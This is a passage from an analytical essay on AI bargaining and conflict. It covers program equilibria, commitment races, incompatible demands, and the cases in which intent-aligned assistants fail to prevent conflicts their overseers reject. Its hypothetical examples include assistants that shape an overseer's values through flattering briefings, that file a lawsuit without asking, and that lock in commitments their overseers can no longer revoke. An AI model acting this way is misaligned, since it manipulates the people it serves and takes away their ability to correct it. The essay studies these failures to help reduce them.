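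### Programs that read each other

AI systems might also solve the problem of broken promises without an arbitrator. The two firms that want to swap research data, but are each tempted to send rubbish, could each hand the decision to a program that can read the other program's code before it acts. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects if it isn't.

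If both firms submit this program, the texts match, both send real data, and each firm gets 1. If Column submits anything else, the texts differ and Row's program defects. Column then gets 0 if its own program defects and −0.5 if it cooperates. Neither firm can gain by switching to another program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The firms cooperate even though they meet only once and have no court to appeal to. Comparing the texts also avoids an endless loop in which each program waits to see what the other will do.

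Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that any stable pair of actions in the original game stays stable when players submit programs that take those actions. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. In games like Bach or Stravinsky, it supports several good outcomes, and the players may still disagree about which to choose.

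Tennenholtz's program is also brittle, because a single extra space in one copy makes both defect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls this equilibrium fragile and unlikely to arise in practice. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out that AI systems managing two different charitable funds would naturally contain different code, if only because the funds support different causes.

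They recommend a sturdier program of Oesterheld's, which cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations cooperates outright. Every program above it then copies that choice, so both cooperate. Against this program, one that always defects gets 1.5 in 1 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, an average payoff of 0.015, which is much less than the 1 it would get by cooperating.

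Language models can already reason about such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85 per cent on a test of understanding strategic code. Populations of models that began with cooperative, deceptive or purely self-interested aims also settled into approximate program equilibria.

All of this depends on the published code being the code that makes the decision, and a firm could publish the cooperative program but run a different one. DiGiovanni and Clifton list this as an obstacle to their scheme, along with the risk that the code will reveal private information to anyone who reads it. They add that a neural network's commitments may be hidden in its learned parameters, where another developer's system may be unable to find them unless the developers have planned for this together. Forethought suggests research on how to show exactly what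 code is running on a physical computer when both parties are in the room with it.

Even that would verify only the computer. If two states each had a first-strike advantage, the program would have to control their missiles, and their generals would have to be unable to override it. A rising power would have to bind its own stronger future government. Each of these arrangements takes control away from the overseers, which is a lot for a state to give up to be believed.

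Partial progress could also make things worse. Clifton warns that modest improvements in commitment and disclosure might not reduce these kinds of conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would end them. A party whose threats become somewhat more credible may make more threats and end up carrying some out.

### One agent in place of two

Wei Dai's idea of AIs that merge takes commitment further. In a version Clifton describes, two AI systems agree on a treaty and build a successor whose goal is to carry it out. Once the successor controls what the two sides used to control, no separate party remains to break the treaty. This would remove the incentive to strike first and the declining power's fear of a stronger rival.

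The difficulty moves to the merger itself, when each side has to check that the successor has the agreed goal and that the other side has handed over everything it promised. A state that keeps a secret arsenal or a way to switch off the successor hasn't merged. Human overseers would have to give up the power to correct the system unilaterally. Dai worried that this power would keep corrigible AIs from merging at all.

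The two sides must also decide how much the successor should care about each of them. In the example with p at 0.6, A would accept any arrangement worth more to it than 0.5, and B would accept any that left A with less than 0.7. Each side therefore has reason to overstate its strength before the merger, just as it would before a treaty. So merging can replace enforcement, but the two sides still need some way to prove what they know.

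These remedies also take time. Clifton suggests that a system racing against rivals might fall dangerously behind while it designs a more transparent successor. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive war before they can build successors or examine an opponent's inner workings. In that case, they may be little better than people at solving the problems Fearon described.

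## Why capable bargainers may still make incompatible demands

Suppose the remedies for secrets and broken promises worked perfectly. Two AI systems could prove any fact about themselves, and each could bind itself to a promise or threat that the other could verify. Fearon's two sides would then agree on the odds of victory and the costs of war. With the earlier figures, both would know that any split giving A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory is better for both than fighting. But A would still want 0.7, and B would still want to concede only 0.5. If A binds itself to take no less than 0.65 and B binds itself to concede no more than 0.55, their demands are incompatible, and they fight even though both knew the cost of war in advance.

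Intelligent bargainers may each have a good reason to commit themselves to a demand, and greater intelligence doesn't obviously remove that reason.

### What bargaining skill leaves open

Stefan Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares the problem to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments were broadly aligned with human values, in that both would have considered nuclear war a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. Torges thinks each would probably have preferred complete surrender to that war. He argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been certain of avoiding nuclear war.

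The Cuban missile crisis is a rough guide to bargaining between capable AI agents. The Soviet Union had shipped missiles to Cuba in secret, and neither government could easily make binding commitments, but better AI might remove both problems. The crisis also ended in a deal. Torges's argument depends less on this history than on two problems he thinks would remain between the most capable agents.

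Torges calls the bargaining problem in Bach or Stravinsky the mixed-motive coordination problem. In his larger example, one side proposes how to divide a territory, and war follows if the other side rejects the proposal. Suppose the proposer offers the 40 per cent that it considers fair, but the responder has committed to rejecting anything under half. The two sides then go to war, even though the proposer thought its offer was decent.

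A responder that had not bound itself would accept 40 per cent, since war is worse. But if others know that it accepts anything better than war, they will offer it barely more than it would get by fighting, and a firm minimum protects it from that. Torges points out that an AI might acquire such a minimum without anyone choosing it, because training against other agents rewards it or because the AI imitates people who refuse unfair offers. An overseer might also give it one on purpose. Always giving way would avoid the danger, but Torges doubts that developers would accept it. He also considers the objection that opponents can fight a little and then resume bargaining. Strikes often end that way, but very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could rule it out.

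Torges's other problem is prior selection. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to something before seeing the evidence in the case at hand. Suppose an AI threatens to wreck a rival's power station unless the rival hands over some computing capacity. The rival would lose 40 by giving in and 100 if the attack happened, so it should give in only if it thinks the chance that the threatener is committed exceeds 40 per cent. The threatener expects the rival to put that chance at 70 per cent, so it binds itself to attack if refused and makes the threat. The rival puts the chance at 20 per cent and refuses, so the threatener must carry out an attack that hurts them both.

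If both had started from 70 per cent, the rival would have given in. If both had started from 20 per cent, the threatener would have expected a refusal and made no threat. The attack happens only because they started from different figures, and the laws of probability don't determine which figure is right.

If commitments are easy to verify, this particular example no longer works, because the threatener can show its rival that it is bound. But an agent can't prove a choice it hasn't made yet, and each side may have to decide how to bargain before the other has decided. In that case, each side's belief about what the other will choose is also a prior.

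Torges expects both problems to be worst between systems that different developers built separately. An AI's priors and its sense of an acceptable deal may depend on accidents of training, such as its network's random starting values or the agents it practiced against. He compares these differences to those between human cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Torges cites experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, in which Western university students offered 42 to 48 per cent on average, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Most studies that pair people from different cultures find that they cooperate less than people from the same culture do. Torges treats this as weak evidence, since the players may simply have distrusted strangers.

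### Agreeing on how to agree

Two AIs that foresee a clash between their standards of fairness could try to agree on a standard first. Torges argues that this only moves the conflict to the choice of standard, because any standard will favor one side over the other. The concert game with payoffs of 4, 1 for Bach and 2, 2 for Stravinsky illustrates this. The table shows what each friend can expect under the three standards discussed earlier.

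| Standard of fairness | Result | Row expects | Column expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Bach | 4 | 1 |
| Largest product (Nash) | Coin toss | 3 | 1.5 |
| Best for the worse-off friend | Stravinsky | 2 | 2 |

Row and Column rank the standards in opposite orders, so arguing about fairness instead of music leaves them with the same disagreement. They could look for a rule for choosing among the standards, but that rule would also favor one player, and so would a rule for choosing that rule. Torges describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down".

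Because of the regress, moving the dispute up a level doesn't guarantee agreement, but the parties may still agree at some level. People who can't agree on a price often agree to split the difference, and committees that can't agree on a policy agree to vote. A procedure is easiest to agree on when nobody knows yet whom it will favor, which isn't the case for the friends in the table.

Torges thinks many advanced agents might be reasonable enough to work out together which principles a bargaining rule should satisfy, and then accept a rule acceptable to both sides. But he sees no guarantee that AI development will favor agents that reason this way. Development may also have fixed an agent's standard before any deliberation starts.

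Open-mindedness can also encourage stubbornness. If flexible agents end up playing by their stubborn partners' standards, as they did in Stastny and colleagues' experiments, an agent that expects to meet flexible partners has a reason to become stubborn first.

### Races to commit

Daniel Kokotajlo described where this can lead in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). His basic example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

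Kokotajlo considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them "bullies" because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats themselves. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do, so each wants to be first.

In this race, what counts as committing first depends on what an agent knew when it committed, not on the time. If one AI commits on Monday and another commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, the second is as firmly committed as if it had gone first. An AI can also learn about a rival by thinking. If it works out what the rival has probably committed to, it has a reason to yield, so it may want to commit before it thinks very hard. Agents as a group would do better if they learned more before committing, but each one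 gains by committing while it knows less.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that both commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One counts any demand for more than Nash's rule would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet many years later, they find themselves locked into all-out war.

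Two AIs that follow different reasonable rules for dividing a resource can make incompatible demands. Suppose they must divide 100 units of water and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first could use all 100 units, but the second can use only 50. Nash's rule gives them 50 each, because that maximizes the product of what they get. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each two thirds of the most it could use, which is about 67 units for the first and 33 for the second. If the first AI follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they demand 117 units between them, and each thinks the other is unfairly demanding too much. If they swapped rules, they would demand only 83 units and leave 17 unclaimed.

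One objection is that capable agents would see such a disaster coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early pushes agents to act before they are as wise as they will later become. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that people also find it hard to bind themselves, while an AI could do it by altering its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how badly that would have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked. An AI might also be harder to retaliate against than a human bully and care less about its reputation.

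He doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the normal result, and he says he isn't certain the problem is big. His argument applies most directly to agents that respond only to consequences. Many people aren't like this. They resent threats, remember who made them, and will accept a loss to punish a cheat, which is one reason bullying often fails. AI systems that learn from human behavior may pick up some of these habits.

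The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes that agents need to commit quickly (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It argues that an agent loses its advantage only when it learns what the other side has committed to, so it can avoid that information, think for as long as it likes about what to demand, and look only after it has committed. The essay's author later became less sure, because an agent that thinks hard about a rival may imagine it accurately by accident. Even if the method works, it only produces better-considered commitments, because both agents still choose without seeing what the other has chosen.

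### Alice and Bob

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni analyzes why careful agents might prefer not to learn about each other's commitments. The model has two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who can make fully credible commitments and have no secrets that matter. Before they bargain, each settles on a program, a procedure that uses information about the other's program to determine what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. Before settling on one, each can bind itself to part of a program, gather or refuse information about the other's commitments, and spend time thinking or developing new abilities. The two needn't commit at the same moment, and the model doesn't assume that they predict each other correctly.

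Programs that read each other can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, as in the earlier case of the firms swapping research data. In bargaining, the same ability can be used against a partner who is willing to adapt. DiGiovanni describes a program for Alice that demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept, and otherwise accepts no less than half.

In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni examines three ways Bob might try to ensure his demands are compatible with Alice's. The simplest is to read Alice's program before choosing his own. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of a resource, conflict leaves both with nothing, and a trusted server holds a copy of her program. Bob can always avoid conflict this way.

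But Alice can write her program so that it checks whether Bob has visited the server. If he has, he probably did so to adapt to her demands, so she does better by demanding more. If she can't write that check into her program, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand once he has visited. If she demands 60 after he has looked, he gets 40.

Bob could instead bind himself to demanding 60 without looking. He gets 60 if Alice yields and nothing if she doesn't, so he expects more than 40 on average if he thinks the chance that she yields is above two thirds. If he puts that chance at 75 per cent, he expects 45 from not looking, so he binds himself. If Alice faces the same choice and has the same opinion of Bob, she binds herself to 60 as well. Together they demand 120 units when only 100 are available, and both get nothing.

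Neither made an arithmetic error. Each was wrong about the other, but looking, the obvious way to correct that belief, would have invited a higher demand. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives a related example in which the information arrives late, so the agents don't need to avoid it. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. By the time they can check, both successors are bound.

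Bob could also try to avoid a clash by writing a concession into his program. It would demand 60, check whether this clashes with Alice's demand, and drop to 40 if it does. Alice would probably respond by adding a clause that demands more from any program that backs down in a clash, leaving Bob with only his fallback of 40. If Bob's program always conceded as much as necessary, Alice could demand 99. A union has the same problem if it tells an employer that it will call off the strike as soon as the employer refuses to concede. Bob may therefore prefer a program that doesn't back down, despite the risk of incompatible demands.

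Bob's last hope is that Alice reasons as he does. Suppose they were exact copies facing the same situation. Alice would demand whatever Bob demanded, so demanding 60 would get him nothing and demanding 50 would get him 50. Under some theories of rational choice, called acausal, an agent should take this into account even if no signal passes between the two, because its choice determines what a sufficiently similar agent will choose, or is at least strong evidence of it. If all capable agents came to reason in the same way, any two of them could each demand half and expect the other to do the same.

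DiGiovanni objects that two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still reach decisions differently. They may model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other and take different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also have seen different evidence before they committed. DiGiovanni expects several clusters of rational agents rather than a single type, with agents able to predict others in their own cluster but not the rest. Many AI systems may be closely related, which should help. But Torges points out that even systems from the same training procedure can end up bargaining in incompatible ways because of random differences at the start of training.

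Still, agents that treat their own choices as evidence about each other's can have good reason for moderation even if they are only slightly similar. Suppose Bob is sure that Alice will yield to any demand unless her choice mirrors his. If the chance that she mirrors him is one in six, demanding 60 succeeds five times in six and is worth 50 on average, the same as demanding 50, which is certain to succeed. Any greater chance of mirroring makes demanding 50 the better choice.

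### Whether they would predict each other correctly

Standard game theory predicts that rational agents reach an equilibrium, which two demands for 60 are not, because either agent would have done better by yielding. DiGiovanni thinks this prediction depends on agents knowing or correctly guessing each other's actual strategies, so that each can choose the best reply. In bargaining, however, each agent has a reason to commit before finding out the other's strategy.

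Capable agents could still forecast well without looking. They could study each other's records, and theorists have proved that under some conditions players who learn from repeated play approach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that the records may come from dealings where the stakes were much lower or where courts could step in. The other agent has also been revising its own expectations about rivals since then. If Bob gave way in three of four timber negotiations, Alice learns something about how he bargains over timber but not much about what he would do over a missile base. A similar objection applies to the idea that a rational agent can predict another by asking what it would do itself. This works only if there is a single rational thing to do, and whether there is one in Alice and Bob's situation is the point in dispute.

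DiGiovanni's case against equilibrium is plausible, but capable bargainers could make incompatible demands even in equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob must each demand 60 or 40 without seeing the other's choice. If both demand 60, both get nothing. Otherwise, each gets what they demanded. In two of the equilibria, one of them always demands 60 and the other always demands 40, so there is no conflict. In a third, each demands 60 one time in three. A demand for 60 then succeeds two times in three, so it is worth 40 on average, the same as the safe demand, and neither has a reason to change. Their beliefs about each other are accurate, yet both demand 60 in one case out of nine. They can avoid this only if they have some way to know which equilibrium they are in, and Alice and Bob would each prefer a different one.

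### What would make failure impossible

Some conditions would rule out incompatible demands. If Alice and Bob are exact copies with the same evidence and they know it, each can be certain that if it demands an even split, the other will too. If one can commit visibly while the other still can't commit at all, the slower one will adapt and they won't clash. Torges notes that coordination is close to guaranteed when one developer is clearly ahead, but not in a close race. The side that is behind gets a smaller share, however, so each side has a reason to avoid falling behind.

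The overseers could also agree beforehand on how their agents will reason. In an online discussion of the prior selection problem, one participant observed that it arises only because the agents don't know enough about their partners. If overseers could coordinate completely, they could rule out incompatible assumptions by giving both agents the same priors and the same way of choosing among deals, or by deploying one agent for everybody.

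Overseers may coordinate only partially, since nobody can foresee every situation the agents will meet. They might agree on procedures for only the most important encounters. These procedures could include a standard for judging how fair a proposal is and a common method for turning evidence that both sides have seen into a probability.

The threat against the power station shows why the agents need a common method. They couldn't report their own estimates and take the average, because the target of a threat gains by pretending to doubt it. If both instead had to use the estimate that best fits the shared data under a formula chosen in advance, and that estimate came out at 30 per cent, the threatener would know that the rival would refuse and would have no reason to make the threat.

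A partial agreement lowers the chance of failure but doesn't remove it. The agents may meet a situation that the agreement doesn't cover, or disagree about whether it does. The overseers also have to reach the agreement first, and each possible standard will favor somebody. Torges thinks today's developers are better placed to reach one than later, more far-sighted agents. That claim matters for deciding which work can wait.

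### What would make it rarer or cheaper

Other remedies should make the danger less likely or less harmful, though they don't remove it. The simplest is to choose a deal that stands out. If two strangers must divide $100 without talking, an even split is an obvious guess, and each can expect the other to think so too. Game theorists call such an outcome a focal point. A fair demand is also safer than a greedy one, because more kinds of partner will accept it. Even splits should therefore be common among capable agents with similar claims. They help less in cases like the division of water, where one side considers 50–50 obvious and the other considers it lopsided.

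One proposal tries to protect fair bargainers without requiring them to refuse every unfair demand. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100, Bob thinks half is fair, and Alice demands 60. Bob accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths, so her demand is worth slightly less than 50 to her on average. If she demands 80, he accepts with a probability slightly below five eighths. Alice therefore can never gain on average by asking for more than half.

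This works well if Alice knows about the policy and responds to it. If she has already bound herself to 60 without checking his policy, Bob still refuses about one time in six. The policy also depends on what he considers fair. In the water example, the AI that follows Nash's rule would accept its partner's demand for 67 units just under three quarters of the time. The risk of war would fall from certainty to about one in four, a large improvement but hardly a solution if the war would be catastrophic.

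The optimistic essay about commitment races instead proposes scaling the damage to the size of the overlap. In its example, two agents each commit to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so a small overlap destroys 6 per cent of the pie instead of all of it. If each agent demanded 60 per cent and allowed the other 40, the same rule would leave each with 20 per cent. The author expects superintelligent agents to overlap only slightly, because they would understand each other's biases.

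The essay's author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument that fair commitments would prevail. An agent could add an exception that yields to any opponent that made itself rigid without knowing about the exception. By the author's own reasoning, the agent loses nothing by doing this, because an opponent that didn't know about the exception can't have been responding to it. But if many agents add the exception, others gain by becoming rigid without knowing about it, and the race starts again. The author still thinks the graded penalties might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

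A more philosophical remedy is to make agents updateless. An updateless agent keeps to the plan that would have looked best before it learned certain facts, even after it has learned them. An updateless Bob could read Alice's program without becoming easy to exploit, because he would respond only in ways that his earlier self would have endorsed. Alice would gain nothing by demanding more from him just because he had read her program.

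An agent's earlier plan may be a poor one if the agent knew little when it made it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes that when an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it should revise its prior and use the revised prior to reconsider its commitments. An AI that bound itself to Nash's rule before it had heard of any other could then ask what it would have chosen had it known about the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. This would prevent some of the crude early commitments that worry Kokotajlo.

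Updatelessness doesn't remove the conflict between Alice and Bob, who knew all the options. DiGiovanni notes that an updateless Bob still has to decide whether to act on what he reads. Suppose he resolves in advance to demand 60 even if he learns that Alice has demanded 60, because he expects this to make her yield. If Alice has made the same resolution, their demands are incompatible even though both can read everything. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once.

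Agents could also accept that they will sometimes clash and arrange for clashes to do less harm. DiGiovanni thinks capable AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. For example, they might commit to honoring the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni doesn't think AIs are overwhelmingly likely to use these improvements, because an AI or a person could make an early commitment that rules them out.

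The prospect of a terrible war also deters risky demands. Bob was willing to gamble because conflict was worth 0 to him and the safe choice was worth 40. If conflict were worth −1,000 to him, he would need to be more than 98 per cent sure that Alice would yield before he demanded 60 without seeing her demand. Two bargainers who dread a war should therefore rarely risk one, and DiGiovanni rejects the idea that incompatible demands are inevitable.

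This deterrent is weaker for a bargainer that has little to lose or likes to gamble. Intelligence would help Bob estimate how likely Alice is to yield, but it would not determine how bad a war is or how much risk to accept. An AI acting for someone else has to get those values from its overseer or, failing that, from its training.

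## When an aligned assistant would not prevent a conflict its overseer rejects

An aligned assistant that doesn't know how much risk its overseer would accept can ask, and the third premise relies on this. If assistants check with their overseers before doing anything drastic, even two that have made incompatible demands should stop short of a war that neither overseer wants. In *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think asking could sometimes fail, and they try to work out when.

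### Conflict that the overseer would not have approved

They want an assistant to prevent unendorsed conflict, meaning conflict that the overseer, on reflection at the time of deploying the AI, would not have approved. They chose this definition over the simpler test of whether the overseer objects when the conflict starts, because that test could miss two cases they want to include.

In one case, the overseer made a mistake in designing the assistant. Suppose a port authority sets its assistant to threaten to exclude any shipping line that won't pay higher fees, without considering what happens if a line still refuses. When one does, the authority fears that other lines will stop taking it seriously, so it approves an exclusion that costs both sides a lot of money. It approves only because of how it set up the assistant, which it would have done differently with more thought.

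In the other case, the AI has corrupted the overseer's preferences. A mayor who would once have laughed at the idea of suing the neighboring town may be eager to sue after a year of the assistant's briefings about that town's bad faith.

The definition excludes conflict that the overseer wanted from the start. If a government deploys AI to conquer its neighbor, making the assistant more cooperative would not solve the problem. Somebody would have to change the government's motives.

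It can be hard to say what an overseer would have approved. A government might support a war because it has learned something important since deployment, not because anyone misled it. The fair test is probably what the government would have concluded if it had considered this possibility beforehand. But nobody can observe that, and a government of quarrelling factions might not have reached a single conclusion.

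### Two failures at once

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that must combine to cause it. In their tree, intent-aligned systems enter a conflict that their overseers do not endorse only if two things go wrong. First, an assistant lacks an ability it needs to cooperate, or misunderstands its overseer's preferences about cooperation. Second, consulting the overseer fails to stop the conflict.

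An intent-aligned assistant can still fail to prevent a conflict its overseer rejects, because it can try to do what its overseer wants and do it badly. It may be unable to make a promise that the other side believes, or it may commit itself too soon. It may also misjudge its overseer. A farmer's assistant might underestimate how much she would hate a lawsuit against her neighbor over water. Or it might know this but not know how she would want to think about a hard case, such as whether to take seriously the neighbor's different idea of a fair share. If she has never considered the question, the assistant can learn little about it from her past behavior. A more intelligent assistant may not be able to work out the answer either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields like mathematics but doesn't determine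 how to trade one value against another.

Unendorsed conflict occurs only if the assistant makes a serious bargaining mistake and asking the overseer doesn't prevent it, but a fast-moving crisis makes both failures more likely. Suppose an assistant makes such a mistake in one dangerous encounter out of 20, and asking the overseer, when there is time, catches nine mistakes out of ten. If the two failures were unrelated, one encounter in 200 would end in unendorsed conflict. If half of the mistakes happen in crises that leave no time to ask, the figure rises to about one in 36.

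Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which agents share people's objective almost perfectly and still reach a terrible result. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The overall quality of the service is the lower of the two numbers, and people care only about that. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equally good. The table shows one agent's payoffs for some of the choices.

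| | Other chooses 7 | Other chooses 6 | Other chooses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses 7** | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| **Agent chooses 6** | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| **Agent chooses 5** | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| **Agent chooses 4** | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If both agents choose quality 7, each gets 9. But if one drops to 6, it gets 10. The other then does best to drop to 5, and so on down. In the only equilibrium both choose 0, which gives each agent 2 and gives people a worthless service. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that agents using typical learning methods, with each considering only its own payoff, would end up there too. The result would be the same if quality ran from 0 to 1,000, which would make the bonus of 4 small by comparison.

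The game can also describe two assistants, each perfectly loyal to a different group of people, where the groups' aims differ slightly. If the assistants asked permission one step at a time, each group might approve every step of a descent it would reject as a whole. For example, when both parts have quality 5, each group gets 7, and an assistant could truthfully offer its group 8 for dropping to 4. A better assistant would explain where the steps lead, and the groups could then agree on 7 for both. This deal is easy to choose because it treats them alike, and programs that read each other's code could keep it. So the example doesn't show that agents able to make binding agreements would fail.

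### When asking doesn't help

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni consider six situations in which consultation might not prevent a catastrophic decision. In the simplest, the assistant can't reach its overseer. For example, jamming might cut the radio link to a navy's unmanned patrol boat just as a foreign boat refuses to leave a disputed channel. The patrol boat's assistant would then have to decide alone whether to ram the other boat or withdraw.

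Even an available overseer may respond too slowly. A power company's assistant might detect what looks like an attack by a rival's system and have two seconds to strike back before it loses control of the grid. Automated systems already act this fast. Conitzer and Oesterheld point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9 per cent in a very short time and high-frequency trading played a major role.

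*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that this problem is general. People's wishes conflict, and AI systems that faithfully pursue them will act far too fast for any existing human procedure to resolve the conflicts. It adds that only democratic procedures could resolve them, because no AI would have the consent of everyone affected. That seems too strong. Companies often accept rulings from unelected arbitrators, and they might accept an AI arbitrator too. But they would have to choose it before the crisis, because they could not agree on one in two seconds.

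An overseer with plenty of time can still give a bad answer if something has corrupted the overseer's values. Suppose a trade minister has relied for years on an assistant trained to produce briefings the minister rates highly. The minister gave high ratings to stories of foreign treachery, so the assistant supplied more of them. When it asks whether to impose a ruinous embargo, the minister agrees at once. The assistant asked, but its own briefings had helped shape the answer. Christiano would presumably call this a failure of alignment, as he did with the system that kept its board happy while drifting from what the board wanted. The overseer would still have trouble noticing it.

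An assistant may also fail to prevent such a conflict because it is wrongly confident that it knows what its overseer wants, so it doesn't ask. Suppose an inventor has rejected 40 low offers for a patent. When someone offers $2 million, her assistant concludes that she would rather go to court, so it turns down the offer and files a lawsuit. She would have taken the money, because a trial will make her medical history public.

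Sometimes the overseer has deliberately arranged not to be consulted. A mining company facing a strike might hand the whole negotiation to its assistant and publicly give up the power to overrule it, so that the union will believe its final offer. If the union has already bound itself to a higher figure, the mine closes. The company would now gladly concede, but it can no longer overrule the assistant.

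The remaining case is lock-in, where later and more capable agents can't undo an early choice. Suppose two countries build their defenses around assistants whose workings no outsider can examine. Years later, in a crisis, both presidents tell their assistants to make peace, but neither assistant can prove that it isn't about to strike first. Both assistants understand their instructions, but the presidents needed to be consulted years earlier, when engineers were choosing the design.

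### A promise the overseer can take back

The mining company's choice involves a tradeoff, because a threat or promise is less credible if the overseer can withdraw it, but an overseer who can't withdraw it can't correct a mistake.

Suppose one country's assistant warns a neighbor that it will retaliate if the neighbor seizes an island. The island is worth 10 to the neighbor, but retaliation would leave the neighbor 30 worse off than before. The neighbor holds back only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 25 per cent. If nobody can recall the threat, the chance is close to 100 per cent. If the president can recall it, and the neighbor expects the president to do so nine times out of ten, the chance is 10 per cent. Seizing the island is then worth 6 on average, so the neighbor seizes it.

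A president who wants the warning to work therefore has a reason to give up the power to call off the retaliation. This may keep the peace most of the time. But if the neighbor doesn't believe the threat, or has already bound itself to seize the island, the retaliation goes ahead and the president can't stop it.

For promises, the two countries could compromise by arranging that an assistant's promise lapses only if both presidents agree. The country that benefits from the promise will refuse to cancel it unless offered something better, so the promise remains binding, but the presidents can still correct a mistake that hurts them both. The same arrangement would not work for threats, because the target would always agree to cancel them.

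In ordinary commerce, the tension between staying free to correct an assistant and making binding promises through it is mild. A company that switches off its purchasing assistant still owes money under the contracts the assistant made, because a court will enforce them. Two great powers have no such court, so they may have to build the enforcement into the assistants themselves and lose some control over them.

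### What a careful assistant would do

Defenders of the third premise can reply that a capable assistant would foresee these problems and act early. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni agree that an intent-aligned AI should check its understanding of the overseer whenever it can, especially before doing anything irreversible. The patrol boat's assistant could ask before leaving port what to do if the radio fails. The power company's assistant could arrange with its rival's assistant that both will wait long enough for their owners to talk, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall.

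Asking also protects against false confidence. If the inventor's assistant is 99 per cent sure that she wants to sue, and an unwanted lawsuit would cost her $500,000, then failing to ask costs her $5,000 on average, while answering a question takes her a minute. The mining company's assistant could refuse to make a rash commitment, or at least warn the company that the union may be binding itself as well.

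These precautions do little for the trade minister, who will give the same answer however often the assistant asks. They also come too late for the two presidents. The waiting period is itself an agreement, so each side must trust the other not to use the time to attack.

Developers have begun to put some of this caution into published rules. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and explained the revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

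Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* includes several of the Spec's examples that would apply to a negotiating assistant. Before booking a business trip, a model should propose limits to the user, such as a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It must stay within them, even if exceeding them would serve the user. If the user tells it to get a $150 airline fee waived by any means, and only bereaved passengers qualify, it may not invent a death in the family. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. Even with permission to pay a supplier's regular bills under $5,000, it should stop if the supplier's bank details change.

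*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes more general rules, under which a model should check with users if it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection. This is close to the test that Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni use. The model may help people think about what they will want later, but it must not treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have made. An assistant that followed this rule would have asked the inventor before suing.

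The revised Spec also requires models to support people's efforts to oversee them, correct them and shut them down, and forbids them to get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act. Models must treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in tests, unless somebody explicitly tells them otherwise, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also notes. This matters in a crisis because an assistant that mistook a real naval confrontation for an exercise would have little reason to be careful.

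A model that always supports correction would be of little use to the mining company in its standoff, because any union official who had read the rule would know that the company could still back down. OpenAI's rule therefore keeps overseers in control but gives them less bargaining power. That looks like a good tradeoff in most disputes, but an overseer who badly wants to make a threat credible may turn to other software.

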